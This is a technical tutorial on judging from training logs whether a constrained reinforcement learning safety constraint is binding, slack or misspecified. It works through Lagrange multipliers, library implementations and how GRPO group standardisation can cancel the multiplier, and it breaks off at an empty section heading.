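# Reading training logs to judge whether a safety constraint is binding, slack or misspecified

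## Constraints in training, and what binding, slack and misspecified mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use the method to teach simulated robots to walk, and AI companies use it to shape the answers of language models. The score, called the reward, rarely covers everything the designers care about. A robot rewarded for speed may wear out its motors, and a chatbot rewarded for helpfulness may help with things it should not. Designers can add a safety constraint, which caps the average of a number that measures the harm.

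During training, the software logs that number, the reward and the current strength of the penalty on the harm. An engineer reads the log to judge whether the constraint is binding (it changes what the system learns), slack (the system would have stayed under the cap anyway) or misspecified (the cap is on the wrong thing). Binding and slack have exact meanings from the mathematics of constrained optimisation.

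### The constrained problem

A policy, written $\pi$, is the system's rule for choosing actions: for each situation it gives a probability to every available action. In a language model the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the policy is the model itself. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode (for a chatbot, usually one response). The average total reward per episode is the return, $J_R(\pi)$. The training system also records a cost, the number that stands for the harm, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its average per episode. The designers choose a limit $d$ and look for the policy that solves

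$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The margin is $d - J_C(\pi)$, which is negative when the policy violates the constraint. Researchers call this kind of task a constrained Markov decision process. Many discount rewards and costs, weighting those $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. Others cap the average cost per step or the probability of a bad event.

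A simpler approach is to drop the limit and subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the right multiple, or penalty weight, is hard to choose. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) tested this approach on six simulated robots whose average motor torque was supposed to stay under 25%. A weight of 0.1 brought a two-legged walker down to 13.6%, well below the limit, but left a swimming robot at 32.8%, so the weight has to be tuned for each robot. With a constraint, the designer sets the limit and the algorithm searches for the weight.

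### The Lagrangian and the multiplier update

The search works through a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d).$$

Here $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier, the current penalty weight on cost, and the bracket is how far average cost exceeds the limit. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise $L$ by using reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as its reward.

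The other part adjusts the weight. After measuring the average cost on recent episodes, the software sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If $\eta = 0.01$, the limit is 25 and the measured cost is 35, the multiplier rises by 0.1. If the cost is 15, it falls by 0.1. The floor at zero matters, because a policy with a comfortable margin would otherwise push $\lambda$ negative, and training would then start paying the system for harm.

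The policy usually learns faster than the multiplier changes, so at any moment the policy is roughly the best response to the current penalty. The convergence proof by Tessler and colleagues requires this difference in speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes PPO-Lagrangian as the most common implementation today. It uses the penalised reward in PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and keeps separate running estimates of future reward and future cost.

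### A two-action example

Suppose each episode consists of one choice. A risky action earns reward 10 at cost 40, and a safe action earns 4 at cost 5. The policy picks the risky action with probability $p$, so

$$J_R = 4 + 6p, \qquad J_C = 5 + 35p.$$

On a plot of return against average cost, the policies lie on a straight line from (5, 4) to (40, 10), so each extra unit of cost adds $6/35 = 0.171$ units of return. This line is the frontier, the highest return attainable at each level of average cost.

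Take a limit of 25. The policy may raise $p$ until $5 + 35p = 25$, which gives a risky share of 0.571 and a return of 7.43. Without the limit it would choose the risky action every time and earn 10, so the constraint is binding. To find the multiplier, substitute into the Lagrangian:

$$L = 4 + 20\lambda + p\,(6 - 35\lambda).$$

If $\lambda$ is below $6/35$, the last bracket is positive and the best response is always to take the risk; if $\lambda$ is above $6/35$, it is never to take it. A mixture can be a best response only at exactly $\lambda^* = 6/35 \approx 0.171$, where $p$ drops out.

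If the limit is 50 instead, the always-risky policy has a cost of 40 and satisfies the constraint with a margin of 10. The constraint is slack because training would have found the same best policy without it, and $\lambda^* = 0$.

No policy can meet a limit of 3, because even the always-safe policy has a cost of 5. Every update therefore adds at least $2\eta$ to the multiplier, which keeps growing until the run ends unless the code caps it.

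### Complementary slackness, and the multiplier as a price

The first two cases follow a general rule called complementary slackness. At the optimum,

$$\lambda^* \ge 0, \qquad d - J_C(\pi^*) \ge 0, \qquad \lambda^*\,(d - J_C(\pi^*)) = 0.$$

Since the product is zero, at least one factor must be zero. If the multiplier is positive, cost equals the limit, and if cost is below the limit, the multiplier is zero. In the example, the products are $0.171 \times 0$ and $0 \times 10$.

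The rule holds only at the optimum. Halfway through a run, the multiplier and the margin are often both positive, which means only that the multiplier is falling.

The value of $\lambda^*$ is also the rate at which the best attainable return grows as the limit loosens, $\partial J_R^* / \partial d = \lambda^*$, which economists call a shadow price. Moving the limit from 25 to 26 lets the risky share grow by $1/35$ and raises the return from 7.43 to 7.60, a gain of 0.171. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that such a prediction holds for the best solution after re-optimising at the new limit. It does not predict how the old policy would perform.

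The multiplier $\lambda^*$ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost. If an engineer divides all costs and the limit by ten, $\lambda^*$ rises from about 0.17 to 1.71, but the best policy stays the same. So one can't judge whether a multiplier of 0.17 is large or small without knowing the scales of both the reward and the cost.

The multiplier also predicts the effect of only small changes to the limit. At a constant 0.171 per unit, relaxing the limit from 25 to 50 would add 4.29 to the return. The actual gain is 2.57, because the policy takes no additional risk once the limit passes 40.

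Rawat gives a less artificial example, a simulated factory that maximises profit under a carbon budget. The problem is small enough to solve exactly. With a budget of 31.35, the best return is 186.4 and the true multiplier is 1.20. Without a budget, the best return is 273.0. The constraint is strongly binding, because the budget is only 30% of what the unconstrained optimum emits. A learning algorithm using the multiplier update reached a multiplier of 1.40, emissions of 28.44 and a return of 178.4. A positive multiplier with a real margin of 2.9 would violate complementary slackness, but the standard error on the emissions is 3.60, so the margin may be noise. The learner had also settled on a deterministic policy, whereas the exact optimum randomises between dirty and clean energy in one state. A learned multiplier is an estimate of the true one, and here it was about 17% too high.

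### Why the multiplier can be trusted in theory, and less so with a neural network

Interpreting $\lambda$ as a shadow price requires some value of $\lambda$ to make the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. In general optimisation this can fail. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least as high as the constrained optimum, because the penalty term is never negative for a policy that respects the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds over all $\lambda$ may still be above the constrained optimum, and the difference is called the duality gap.

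In the two-action example with $d = 25$, the bound is $10 - 15\lambda$ for multipliers below 0.171 and $4 + 20\lambda$ above. Its lowest point is 7.43, which equals the constrained optimum, so the gap is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds generally, even though the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that at least one policy stays strictly under the limit (Slater's condition), and that the policy can be any probability distribution over actions. Its main step is to show that, for any two policies, there is a third whose return and cost are both the weighted average of theirs. The frontier therefore never dips below a line joining two of its points, and another line, with slope $\lambda^*$, can touch it from above at the limit. For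 tasks with finitely many states and actions the result is older, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) treats it as standard, since the problem then reduces to a linear program.

A neural network is not free to be any distribution. Paternain and colleagues assume a network that can match every policy to within a total error $\epsilon$ in its action probabilities. They then show that the optimal value of the penalised problem falls short of the true optimum by at most

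$$(B_R + \lambda_\epsilon^* B_C)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

$B_R$ and $B_C$ are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and $\lambda_\epsilon^*$ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last factor multiplies the error by 100. The guarantee also weakens as the multiplier rises, so it is loosest for tight constraints, where it would be most useful. According to the paper, most networks used in practice do not qualify for the guarantee, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution.

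Training adds another error because the algorithm finds only an approximately best response to each penalty. In a test from the same paper, an agent must avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when the best response was computed exactly. It shrank more slowly with a single learning step per multiplier update, and it grew when the policy had a coarser view of the map.

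Even a gap of exactly zero does not by itself identify the optimal policy. At $\lambda^* = 0.171$ every mixture in the two-action example ties, including the always-risky policy, which has a cost of 40. If the update uses exact best responses, the policy never settles on taking the risk with probability 0.571. It takes the risk every time while the multiplier is below 0.171, which raises the multiplier by $15\eta$ per update, and plays safe every time while the multiplier is above 0.171, which lowers it by $20\eta$. Over a long run it takes the risk in 57.1% of updates, so the averages are right even though no single checkpoint is. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a task where an agent must divide its time between regions. They warn that one cannot, in general, stop such a run at an arbitrary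 step and expect a near-optimal policy. This is one reason multipliers oscillate in real logs.

### The verdicts

A constraint is binding if the best policy would earn more reward without it. It is slack if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it. Both definitions compare optimal policies, so neither describes a run at a given moment. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for autonomous driving, makes a similar distinction, using a separate multiplier for each driving situation. A multiplier of zero means the situation is safe, a positive finite value means it is on the boundary, and an infinite value means no action can satisfy the constraint. In practice, the planner treats any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite.

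A constraint is on the borderline between binding and slack when the constrained quantity equals its limit but the multiplier is zero. Lee's example is to minimise $(x-3)^2$ subject to $x \le a$. For $a < 3$ the multiplier is $2(3-a)$, which shrinks smoothly to zero as $a$ approaches 3. At $a = 3$ the solution lies on the boundary but would be the same without the constraint. Theorists often exclude this case by assuming strict complementarity, as *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) does.

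In the two-action example with $d = 40$, the always-risky policy has a cost exactly at the limit, so the constraint is slack by definition. Every multiplier from 0 to 0.171 is optimal, because loosening the limit gains nothing and tightening it by one unit loses 0.171. If the multiplier is at 0.1 when the policy reaches a cost of 40, the overshoot is zero and the multiplier stays at 0.1. The log then shows cost at the limit and a steady positive multiplier, even though the constraint makes no difference to the best policy.

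In the robot experiments of Tessler and colleagues, one constraint was close to the border between slack and binding. With the multiplier held at zero, which removed the constraint from training, the walker used 24.6% torque, just under the 25% limit, and earned a return of 3,364. But a run with a negligible fixed penalty of 0.00001 used 28.4%, so results vary by several points, and a margin of 0.4 points is too small to call the constraint slack with confidence. The run that adjusted its multiplier finished at 25.2% torque with a return of only 592. The limit itself cannot explain the low return, because the unconstrained run had already found a policy that satisfied it and earned more than five times as much. The penalty's effect on learning is a more likely cause.

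A constraint is misspecified if satisfying it perfectly would still not give the designers what they intended. This can happen in three ways.

**The limit is unreachable.** No available policy gets average cost down to $d$, as with the limit of 3 above. This can depend on network size, since a small network may be unable to represent a safe policy that a larger one could.

**The cost does not measure the intended harm.** Suppose the recording software misses half the damage from the risky action and logs a cost of 20 when the true cost is 40. With a limit of 25, a policy that always takes the risky action has a recorded cost of 20, a margin of 5 and a multiplier of zero. The log looks like that of a slack constraint, but the true average cost is 15 over the limit. The same problem occurs in language-model training, where a second model often scores the harm, when the average score differs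 from the true rate.

**The constraint caps the wrong statistic.** At $d = 25$ the optimal policy has an average cost of exactly 25, but 57% of episodes cost 40 and the rest cost 5. If the real safety rule is that no episode may cost more than 30, the violation rate (the share of episodes that break the rule) is 57% even though the policy satisfies the constraint on the mean. One alternative is to cap the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes. Capping it at 25 would allow a risky share of only 2.9% and a return of 4.17, so the choice of statistic can matter more than the choice of limit.

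### Why a satisfied constraint does not settle the verdict

Engineers often report that a run satisfied its constraint, meaning that $J_C \le d$ at the end. In the two-action example, this condition holds in five different situations.

| Policy at the end of the run | Limit | Recorded cost | Return | Optimal multiplier | Satisfied? | Verdict on the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky share 0.571 | 25 | 25 | 7.43 | 0.171 | Yes | Binding |
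| Always safe, because the penalty is still too high | 25 | 5 | 4 | 0.171 | Yes | Binding |
| Always risky | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | Yes | Slack |
| Always risky, with half its harm unrecorded | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Yes | Misspecified: wrong cost |
| Risky share 0.571, when no episode may exceed 30 | 25 | 25 | 7.43 | 0.171 | Yes | Misspecified: wrong statistic |
| Always safe | 3 | 5 | 4 | None finite | No | Misspecified: unreachable |

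Of the cases in the table, only the unreachable limit fails the check, but any binding constraint also fails it early in training, before the multiplier has grown large enough. A constraint with a wide margin can still be binding, as with the always-safe policy under a limit of 25, which has the widest margin in the table. An engineer can distinguish that case from the slack one by the multiplier and the return that a run without the penalty would earn. The binding constraint and the one with the wrong statistic match in every column before the verdict, including the averages. To tell them apart, an engineer needs the costs of individual episodes and a clear statement of what the safety rule was supposed to prevent.

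## What to record, and whether the multiplier reaches the policy

Default training logs often leave out the costs of individual episodes. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library for constrained reinforcement learning, writes one row per epoch, a round in which the software collects new episodes and then updates the policy. The row includes the average cost of the last 50 episodes but not their spread. Anyone who wants to check a rule about single episodes has to save each episode's cost separately.

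| Quantity | Why the verdict depends on it | OmniSafe's default |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost and the limit, in the same units | Their difference is the margin | Undiscounted cost per episode; the limit is in the run's configuration |
| Multiplier, with its starting value, step size and cap | A flat curve can mean a settled multiplier, a tiny step size or a cap | Multiplier in every row; settings in the configuration; no cap |
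| Return without penalties, normalisation or shaping bonuses | It measures what the constraint costs the task | Leaves out penalties and normalisation, keeps bonuses built into the task |
| Task progress, such as success rate | Doing nothing is often the cheapest way to be safe | Episode length only |
| Sizes of the reward and cost gradients | A large multiplier on a tiny gradient has little effect | Absent |

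### Units, settings and scales

OmniSafe adds up the raw cost of every step without discounting, and the multiplier update compares this sum with the limit. The policy learns from discounted estimates. Suppose a robot incurs one unit of cost every 40 steps in an episode of 1,000 steps. The undiscounted cost is 25, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 2.5. An engineer who compares the discounted figure with a limit of 25 sees a margin of 22.5, when the real margin is zero.

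Averaging over 50 episodes also adds a delay. An example configuration in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* collects 20,000 steps per epoch. If each episode lasts 1,000 steps, an epoch contains 20 episodes and the average covers two and a half epochs. The multiplier responds to this average, so it can keep rising after the newest episodes have dropped below the limit.

The log has to show which statistic the limit applies to, because it is not always a sum. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-arm policies inside a learned video simulator that predicts the chance of unwanted contact at each step. Its cost is the mean of the 16 highest predictions in a trajectory, with a limit of 0.2. At the chosen checkpoint the cost was 0.101, which is 0.099 below the limit. The paper cautions that this does not establish that the robot meets the original constraint, which is on accumulated cost, in deployment.

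*SafeDojo* also shows why the multiplier's starting value belongs in the log. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier curve mostly reflects the starting value. The step size is 0.05 and the cost lies between 0 and 1, so one update can lower the multiplier by at most 0.01. After 20 updates, a multiplier that started at 0.6 must still be at least 0.4, whatever the policy did. On one test task, the policy completed 46% of attempts when the multiplier started at 0.1, 74% when it started at 0.2 and 36% when it started at 0.6.

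A cap on the multiplier can be just as misleading. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that make clinical decisions, limits its safety multiplier to 6 because a larger one would destabilise training. The paper acknowledges that training with this cap gives no hard guarantee of meeting the constraint, and it reports the safety levels directly. If a log shows a multiplier flat at 6 and omits the cap, the multiplier appears to have converged, when the cap may have kept it from rising for most of the run. OmniSafe sets no cap by default. Its alternative PID update, which also responds to the accumulated violation and to how fast the violation changes, has a maximum penalty and two normalisation switches, all of which belong in the record.

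The reward the algorithm optimises is the wrong one to plot, because it includes the penalty. In the two-action example, the policy with a risky share of 0.571 has a return of 7.43 and a cost of 25. Raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers its penalised reward from 4.93 to −0.07, so the curve would show a collapse even though the policy had not changed.

OmniSafe avoids this by logging the original reward. But if the task includes a shaping bonus (a small extra reward for partial progress, such as moving towards a goal), the logged return still includes it, so a robot could collect bonuses by circling near the goal without ever reaching it. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the guide to another training library, recommends the unnormalised success rate as the most useful single signal for robot tasks. Episode length also helps, because cost adds up over an episode. A robot that falls over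 halfway through accumulates about half the cost, which looks like an improvement in safety.

The last row of the table requires some extra code. For each action, the algorithm estimates an advantage: how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in the same situation. There is one advantage for reward, $A_R$, and one for cost, $A_C$. From the advantages it computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Without any rescaling, the policy gradient is

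$$g = g_R - \lambda\, g_C,$$

where $g_R$ and $g_C$ are the gradients from reward and cost. Suppose $g_R$ has length 2, $g_C$ has length 0.02 and the multiplier is 5. The penalty then contributes 0.1, a twentieth of the push from the reward, even though 5 looks like a heavy weight. OmniSafe merges the two advantages before it computes a single gradient, so the separate sizes never exist in memory. RLinf logs the length of the combined gradient only. To record both, an engineer can compute the gradient twice on the same batch, once from each advantage, before the policy has moved.

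Normalisation also changes the units of the multiplier. With normalisation switched on for both reward and cost advantages, OmniSafe's buffer subtracts the mean from each but divides only the reward advantages by their standard deviation, $\sigma_R$. The effective penalty per unit of cost, in the original reward units, is therefore $\lambda\sigma_R$. If $\sigma_R$ falls from 10 to 2 during training while the multiplier stays at 0.5, the penalty falls from 5 to 1, but the plotted multiplier curve stays flat.

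### Dividing by one plus the multiplier

OmniSafe and SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a similar library, both combine the advantages as

$$A = \frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1 + \lambda}.$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the policy's steps from growing with the multiplier. It also makes the weight on cost $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which cannot exceed 1.

| Multiplier | Weight on reward | Weight on cost |
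|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On a plot, the climb from 9 to 99 looks much larger than any earlier change, but it raises the weight on cost by only a tenth. Its effect on the policy depends on the gradients. If the reward and cost gradients are equal in length and at right angles, going from 0 to 1 turns the update by 45 degrees, while going from 9 to 99 turns it by less than 6. If the cost gradient is instead a hundred times shorter than the reward gradient, the climb from 9 to 99 turns the update by about 40 degrees, because the penalty only then becomes comparable to the reward. An engineer therefore needs the gradient sizes to tell how much a steep late climb matters.

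The division does not change where training settles, because reward and penalty still balance when $g_R = \lambda g_C$. A settled multiplier therefore still measures how much reward would be gained per unit of loosening the constraint, subject to the scaling of advantages described above.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a related scheme in which the weights on reward and on all the costs add up to 1. With one constraint, a logged cost weight of 0.9 leaves 0.1 for reward, which corresponds to an ordinary multiplier of 9. The weights come from a softmax, so they can get close to zero but never reach it, and a slack constraint has a small positive multiplier in the log.

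### Adam on the multiplier

Under the textbook update, the multiplier's slope is proportional to the distance between cost and the limit. Many libraries use a different rule. OmniSafe makes the multiplier a trainable parameter and updates it with whichever optimiser the user names; plain gradient descent reproduces the textbook update. SafePO uses Adam, which adjusts its steps to the size of recent gradients.

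With $g = J_C - d$ as the violation, Adam keeps two running averages:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2,$$

and changes the multiplier by $\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, after correcting both averages for having started at zero. The constants are the usual defaults. If the violation stays the same, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value, so the multiplier moves by exactly $\eta$ per update whatever the violation is.

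SafePO's documentation uses a limit of 25, a starting multiplier of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and an example cost of 50. The textbook rule would raise the multiplier by 0.875 in one update. Adam raises it by 0.035, and would do the same if the cost were 26. After 100 epochs at either cost, the multiplier is about 3.5 with Adam. Under the textbook rule, it would be about 3.5 at a cost of 26 and 87.5 at a cost of 50.

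The direction of the slope is more reliable, but it lags. Suppose cost stays at 50 for 100 epochs and then drops to 20, five below the limit. The average $m$ still includes the earlier violations, so the multiplier keeps rising for another 17 epochs. A similar lag occurs when the multiplier is at zero. If cost has been five below the limit for a long time and then jumps to five above it, $m$ stays negative for six more epochs, so the multiplier stays at zero while the policy violates the constraint. Under the textbook rule, a multiplier that stays at zero during a violation would suggest a bug.

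Within one run, the multiplier's slope under Adam still carries some information about the size of the gradient, because $v$ averages squared gradients over many past steps. Fifty epochs after the drop from 50 to 20, the multiplier is falling by about 0.008 per epoch, roughly a quarter of the speed at which it rose. But slopes from different runs are not comparable.

An engineer who knows the optimiser and its settings can check the logged multiplier updates by recomputing them, provided each cost is paired with the multiplier it produced. OmniSafe's guide says the multiplier is updated after the policy, but the library's code updates it before, so the multiplier in each row already reflects that row's cost.

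### Group standardisation can cancel the multiplier

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ and using Adam make the multiplier curve harder to interpret, but the multiplier still affects the policy. With Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, the multiplier can have no effect on the policy.

Standard PPO needs a second network to estimate future reward. GRPO avoids it by comparing answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, a scorer gives each one a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm computes

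$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages similar in size for easy and hard prompts.

Suppose two answers to a harmful request have costs of 0.1 and 0.3. The basic reward is 1 minus the cost, and the constraint subtracts a further $\lambda$ times the cost, so the total reward is $1 - (1+\lambda)\cdot\text{cost}$.

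| Multiplier | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +1 and −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 9 | 0 and −2 | −1 | 1 | +1 and −1 |

A multiplier of $\lambda$ scales both the difference between the rewards and their standard deviation by $1+\lambda$, so the advantages don't change. The policy therefore receives the same update with a multiplier of 9 as with no constraint.

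Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, derived this cancellation and observed it in training. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, for 80 steps with four answers per prompt, aiming for it to help with at most 10% of harmful requests. Under ordinary GRPO standardisation, the multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, while the measured cost stayed between 0.15 and 0.21. On held-out test prompts, the model gave harmful answers 10.2% of the time, averaged over three random seeds, compared with 8.9% without any limit. Since the multiplier cancels on harmful prompts, the 1.3-point difference is more likely to be variation between runs than an effect of the penalty.

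This failure is easy to mistake for an unreachable limit from the log alone, because cost stays too high and the multiplier keeps rising. But when Han changed only how the advantages were computed, the multiplier settled at around 2 and harm fell.

### The general case

The cancellation is complete in this example because the reward depends on nothing except the cost. Usually the reward also measures something else, such as whether the answer is useful. Girgis and colleagues worked out what happens then. Let the combined score be $S = \lambda_R R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda_R$ is the weight on reward. If $Z_R$ and $Z_C$ are reward and cost after standardising each within the group, the GRPO advantage is

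$$A = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S} Z_R - \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_C}{\sigma_S} Z_C.$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_S$ come from the group, so the effective weight on cost is $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$, not $\lambda$. With several constraints, each has a weight of the same form, with the same denominator $\sigma_S$. Because $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier also changes the weight on every other term.

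If $\lambda_R = 1$, $\sigma_R = 0.1$, $\sigma_C = 0.4$, and reward and cost are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 0.25 gives reward and cost an effective weight of 0.71 each. A multiplier of 1 gives cost a weight of 0.97 and reward 0.24, and a multiplier of 4 gives cost 0.998 and reward 0.06. Most of the multiplier's effect on these weights occurs before it reaches 1, and the point at which the effect levels off varies from prompt to prompt.

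If every answer in a group gets the same reward, $\sigma_R$ is zero and $\sigma_S = \lambda\sigma_C$. The effective weight on cost is then exactly 1 for any positive multiplier, even 0.001.

The paper also gives a formula for how the policy gradient responds to a change in the multiplier. In the version for ordinary multipliers, which need not add up to 1, it is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{N_C}{\sigma_S} + \frac{N_S\,\text{Cov}(S, C)}{\sigma_S^3}.$$

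$N_C$ is the gradient computed with each answer's cost, minus the group average, as its advantage. $N_S$ is the same gradient with the combined score in place of the cost. The first term is the intended effect, and the second comes from the shared denominator. In the two-answer example, $N_S = -(1+\lambda)N_C$, $\text{Cov}(S,C) = -(1+\lambda)\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_S = (1+\lambda)\sigma_C$, so the second term is $+N_C/\sigma_S$, which cancels the first.

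Girgis and colleagues propose Constrained GRPO, which standardises reward and cost separately and then applies the weights, $A = \lambda_R Z_R - \lambda Z_C$, so the effective weights are the logged ones. *SafeDojo* and *GPAgentBench-2K* both adopted it. However, the multiplier can't be read directly as the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost, because it now trades standard deviations of reward against standard deviations of cost. In the original units, that amount is roughly $\lambda\sigma_R/(\lambda_R\sigma_C)$, which differs between groups. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

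### How the distortion looks in training

The clearest demonstration comes from Girgis and colleagues, who trained an agent on a simulated 10 × 10 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but had to avoid lava, which covered 20% of the squares, and keep its battery above 10%. Each constraint had a limit of 0.01. Training ran for 512,000 episodes, in groups of eight, and they repeated the experiment with five seeds.

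When reward and cost were combined before standardising, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there. The effective weights were much larger than the logged multipliers, and they fluctuated so much that the weights on lava and on the goal swapped order at around 150,000 episodes. The penalty was strongly shaping the policy, but an engineer reading the logs would probably call both constraints slack, because cost was far below the limit and the logged multipliers were close to zero. When reward and cost were standardised separately, the violation rates rose towards the limit, as expected of a binding constraint, and results varied less between seeds.

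In a further test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 brought lava visits close to their minimum under the combined method. This is probably because only reaching the goal earns reward, so in many groups all eight attempts would have the same outcome. In those groups, any positive weight on cost acts as a weight of 1.

The distortion went the other way in the driving experiment. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. The reward included progress and comfort, and the constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the driving direction in 99% of cases. With the combined method, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1 and the weight on reward fell towards zero. The car still did not reach the 99% target, and its progress score kept increasing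 for much of training. With separate standardisation, compliance with the same constraint improved within about 1,000 steps. The car met the target at around step 2,500, and the optimiser moved weight to collisions, which had become more frequent.

The mathematics experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and rewarded short answers. The constraints required correct answers at least 75%, 90% and 95% of the time for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively, and valid format and whole-number answers at least 99% of the time.

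| Test result | Combined, then standardised | Standardised separately |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes: on the drivable area | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| Driving, real scenes: progress | 0.868 | 0.796 |
| Driving, real scenes: overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |
| Driving, synthetic scenes: overall score | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B model: correct | 0.640 | 0.712 |
| Mathematics, 3B model: correct | 0.751 | 0.802 |
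| Mathematics, 7B model: correct | 0.731 | 0.887 |

The difference is largest in the 7B mathematics model, whose answers averaged 120 tokens under the combined method and 257 with separate standardisation. The combined method had therefore led the model to shorten its answers at the expense of correctness, which the constraint was meant to prevent. The combined method gave cost too much influence in the gridworld but too little in these two experiments, so no fixed factor can correct a logged multiplier.

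Constrained GRPO compares less favourably with methods that do not use groups. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.737 on real driving scenes and 0.536 on synthetic ones, and the synthetic score was better than that of either GRPO variant. On the 7B mathematics model, it matched the better GRPO variant with 0.891 correct. The paper also reports that the models met their thresholds on the training problems, but test correctness was 4 to 10 points below the thresholds even with separate standardisation, a shortfall that would not appear in a training log.

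Han compared four ways of computing advantages on the vision-language model, using one seed and a cost corrected against labelled responses. With standardisation in each group, harm was 8.0% without a limit and 10.6% with one. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gave 8.3% and 7.5%, a difference within the noise. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation fails because a larger multiplier inflates it, which shrinks the advantages on harmless prompts instead of strengthening those on harmful ones. The limit reduced harm from 13.3% to 7.1% with no division, and from 8.0% to 5.0% with separate standardisation. Over three seeds, harm with the limit was 4.8% with separate standardisation and 6.1% with no division.

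### Checking that the multiplier changes the gradient

An engineer can test for cancellation without another training run. Save one batch of responses with their rewards and costs, keep the policy fixed, and compute the policy gradient for several values of the multiplier: zero, the current value, and one well above anything in the log. If the multiplier works as intended, the gradients differ by

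$$g(\lambda_2) - g(\lambda_1) = -(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\, g_C.$$

If the code divides by $1+\lambda$, multiplying each gradient by that factor makes the gradients comparable. If the gradients are identical for all values of $\lambda$, the multiplier has no effect on the policy, and the logged curve cannot show whether the constraint is binding, slack or misspecified.

It is best to compare the gradients before clipping and before the policy's optimiser uses them, and to compare direction as well as length. A multiplier that only lengthens the gradient may have little effect, because clipping limits the length and Adam largely cancels a constant factor.

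The high value is necessary because, under GRPO, raising the multiplier can have no effect until it reverses the order of the answers' rewards. In the two-action example, suppose a group contains one risky and one safe answer, with penalised rewards of $10 - 40\lambda$ and $4 - 5\lambda$. At multipliers of 0.05 and 0.15 the risky answer scores higher, so the advantages are +1 and −1 both times and the gradients are the same. At 0.2 the safe answer scores higher and the gradient reverses. Someone who tested only 0.05 and 0.15 would wrongly conclude that the multiplier never reaches the policy. In Han's harmful-prompt groups no positive value reverses the order, so testing a high multiplier distinguishes those groups from this example. The batch must also include groups whose answers differ in cost, because a group with equal costs contributes nothing to $g_C$.

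## Reading the multiplier over time

Under the textbook update, the multiplier is a running total of violations. Between any two points in the log, as long as it stays above zero,

$$\lambda_{\text{end}} - \lambda_{\text{start}} = \eta \sum (J_C - d).$$

The multiplier curve therefore contains no measurement that the cost curve lacks. It is still useful because it adds up small violations that noise hides in the cost curve, and because it shows how heavy a penalty the policy was training against. The equation also implies that if the multiplier has the same value at two points, average cost between them was exactly at the limit, however much the multiplier moved in between, unless the floor at zero cancelled some of the downward updates. In that case, average cost was below the limit.

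The multiplier usually settles above zero, falls to zero, keeps climbing or swings up and down. Each of these shapes can fit more than one verdict (binding, slack or misspecified). The arithmetic below assumes plain gradient steps unless otherwise stated.

### Settling above zero

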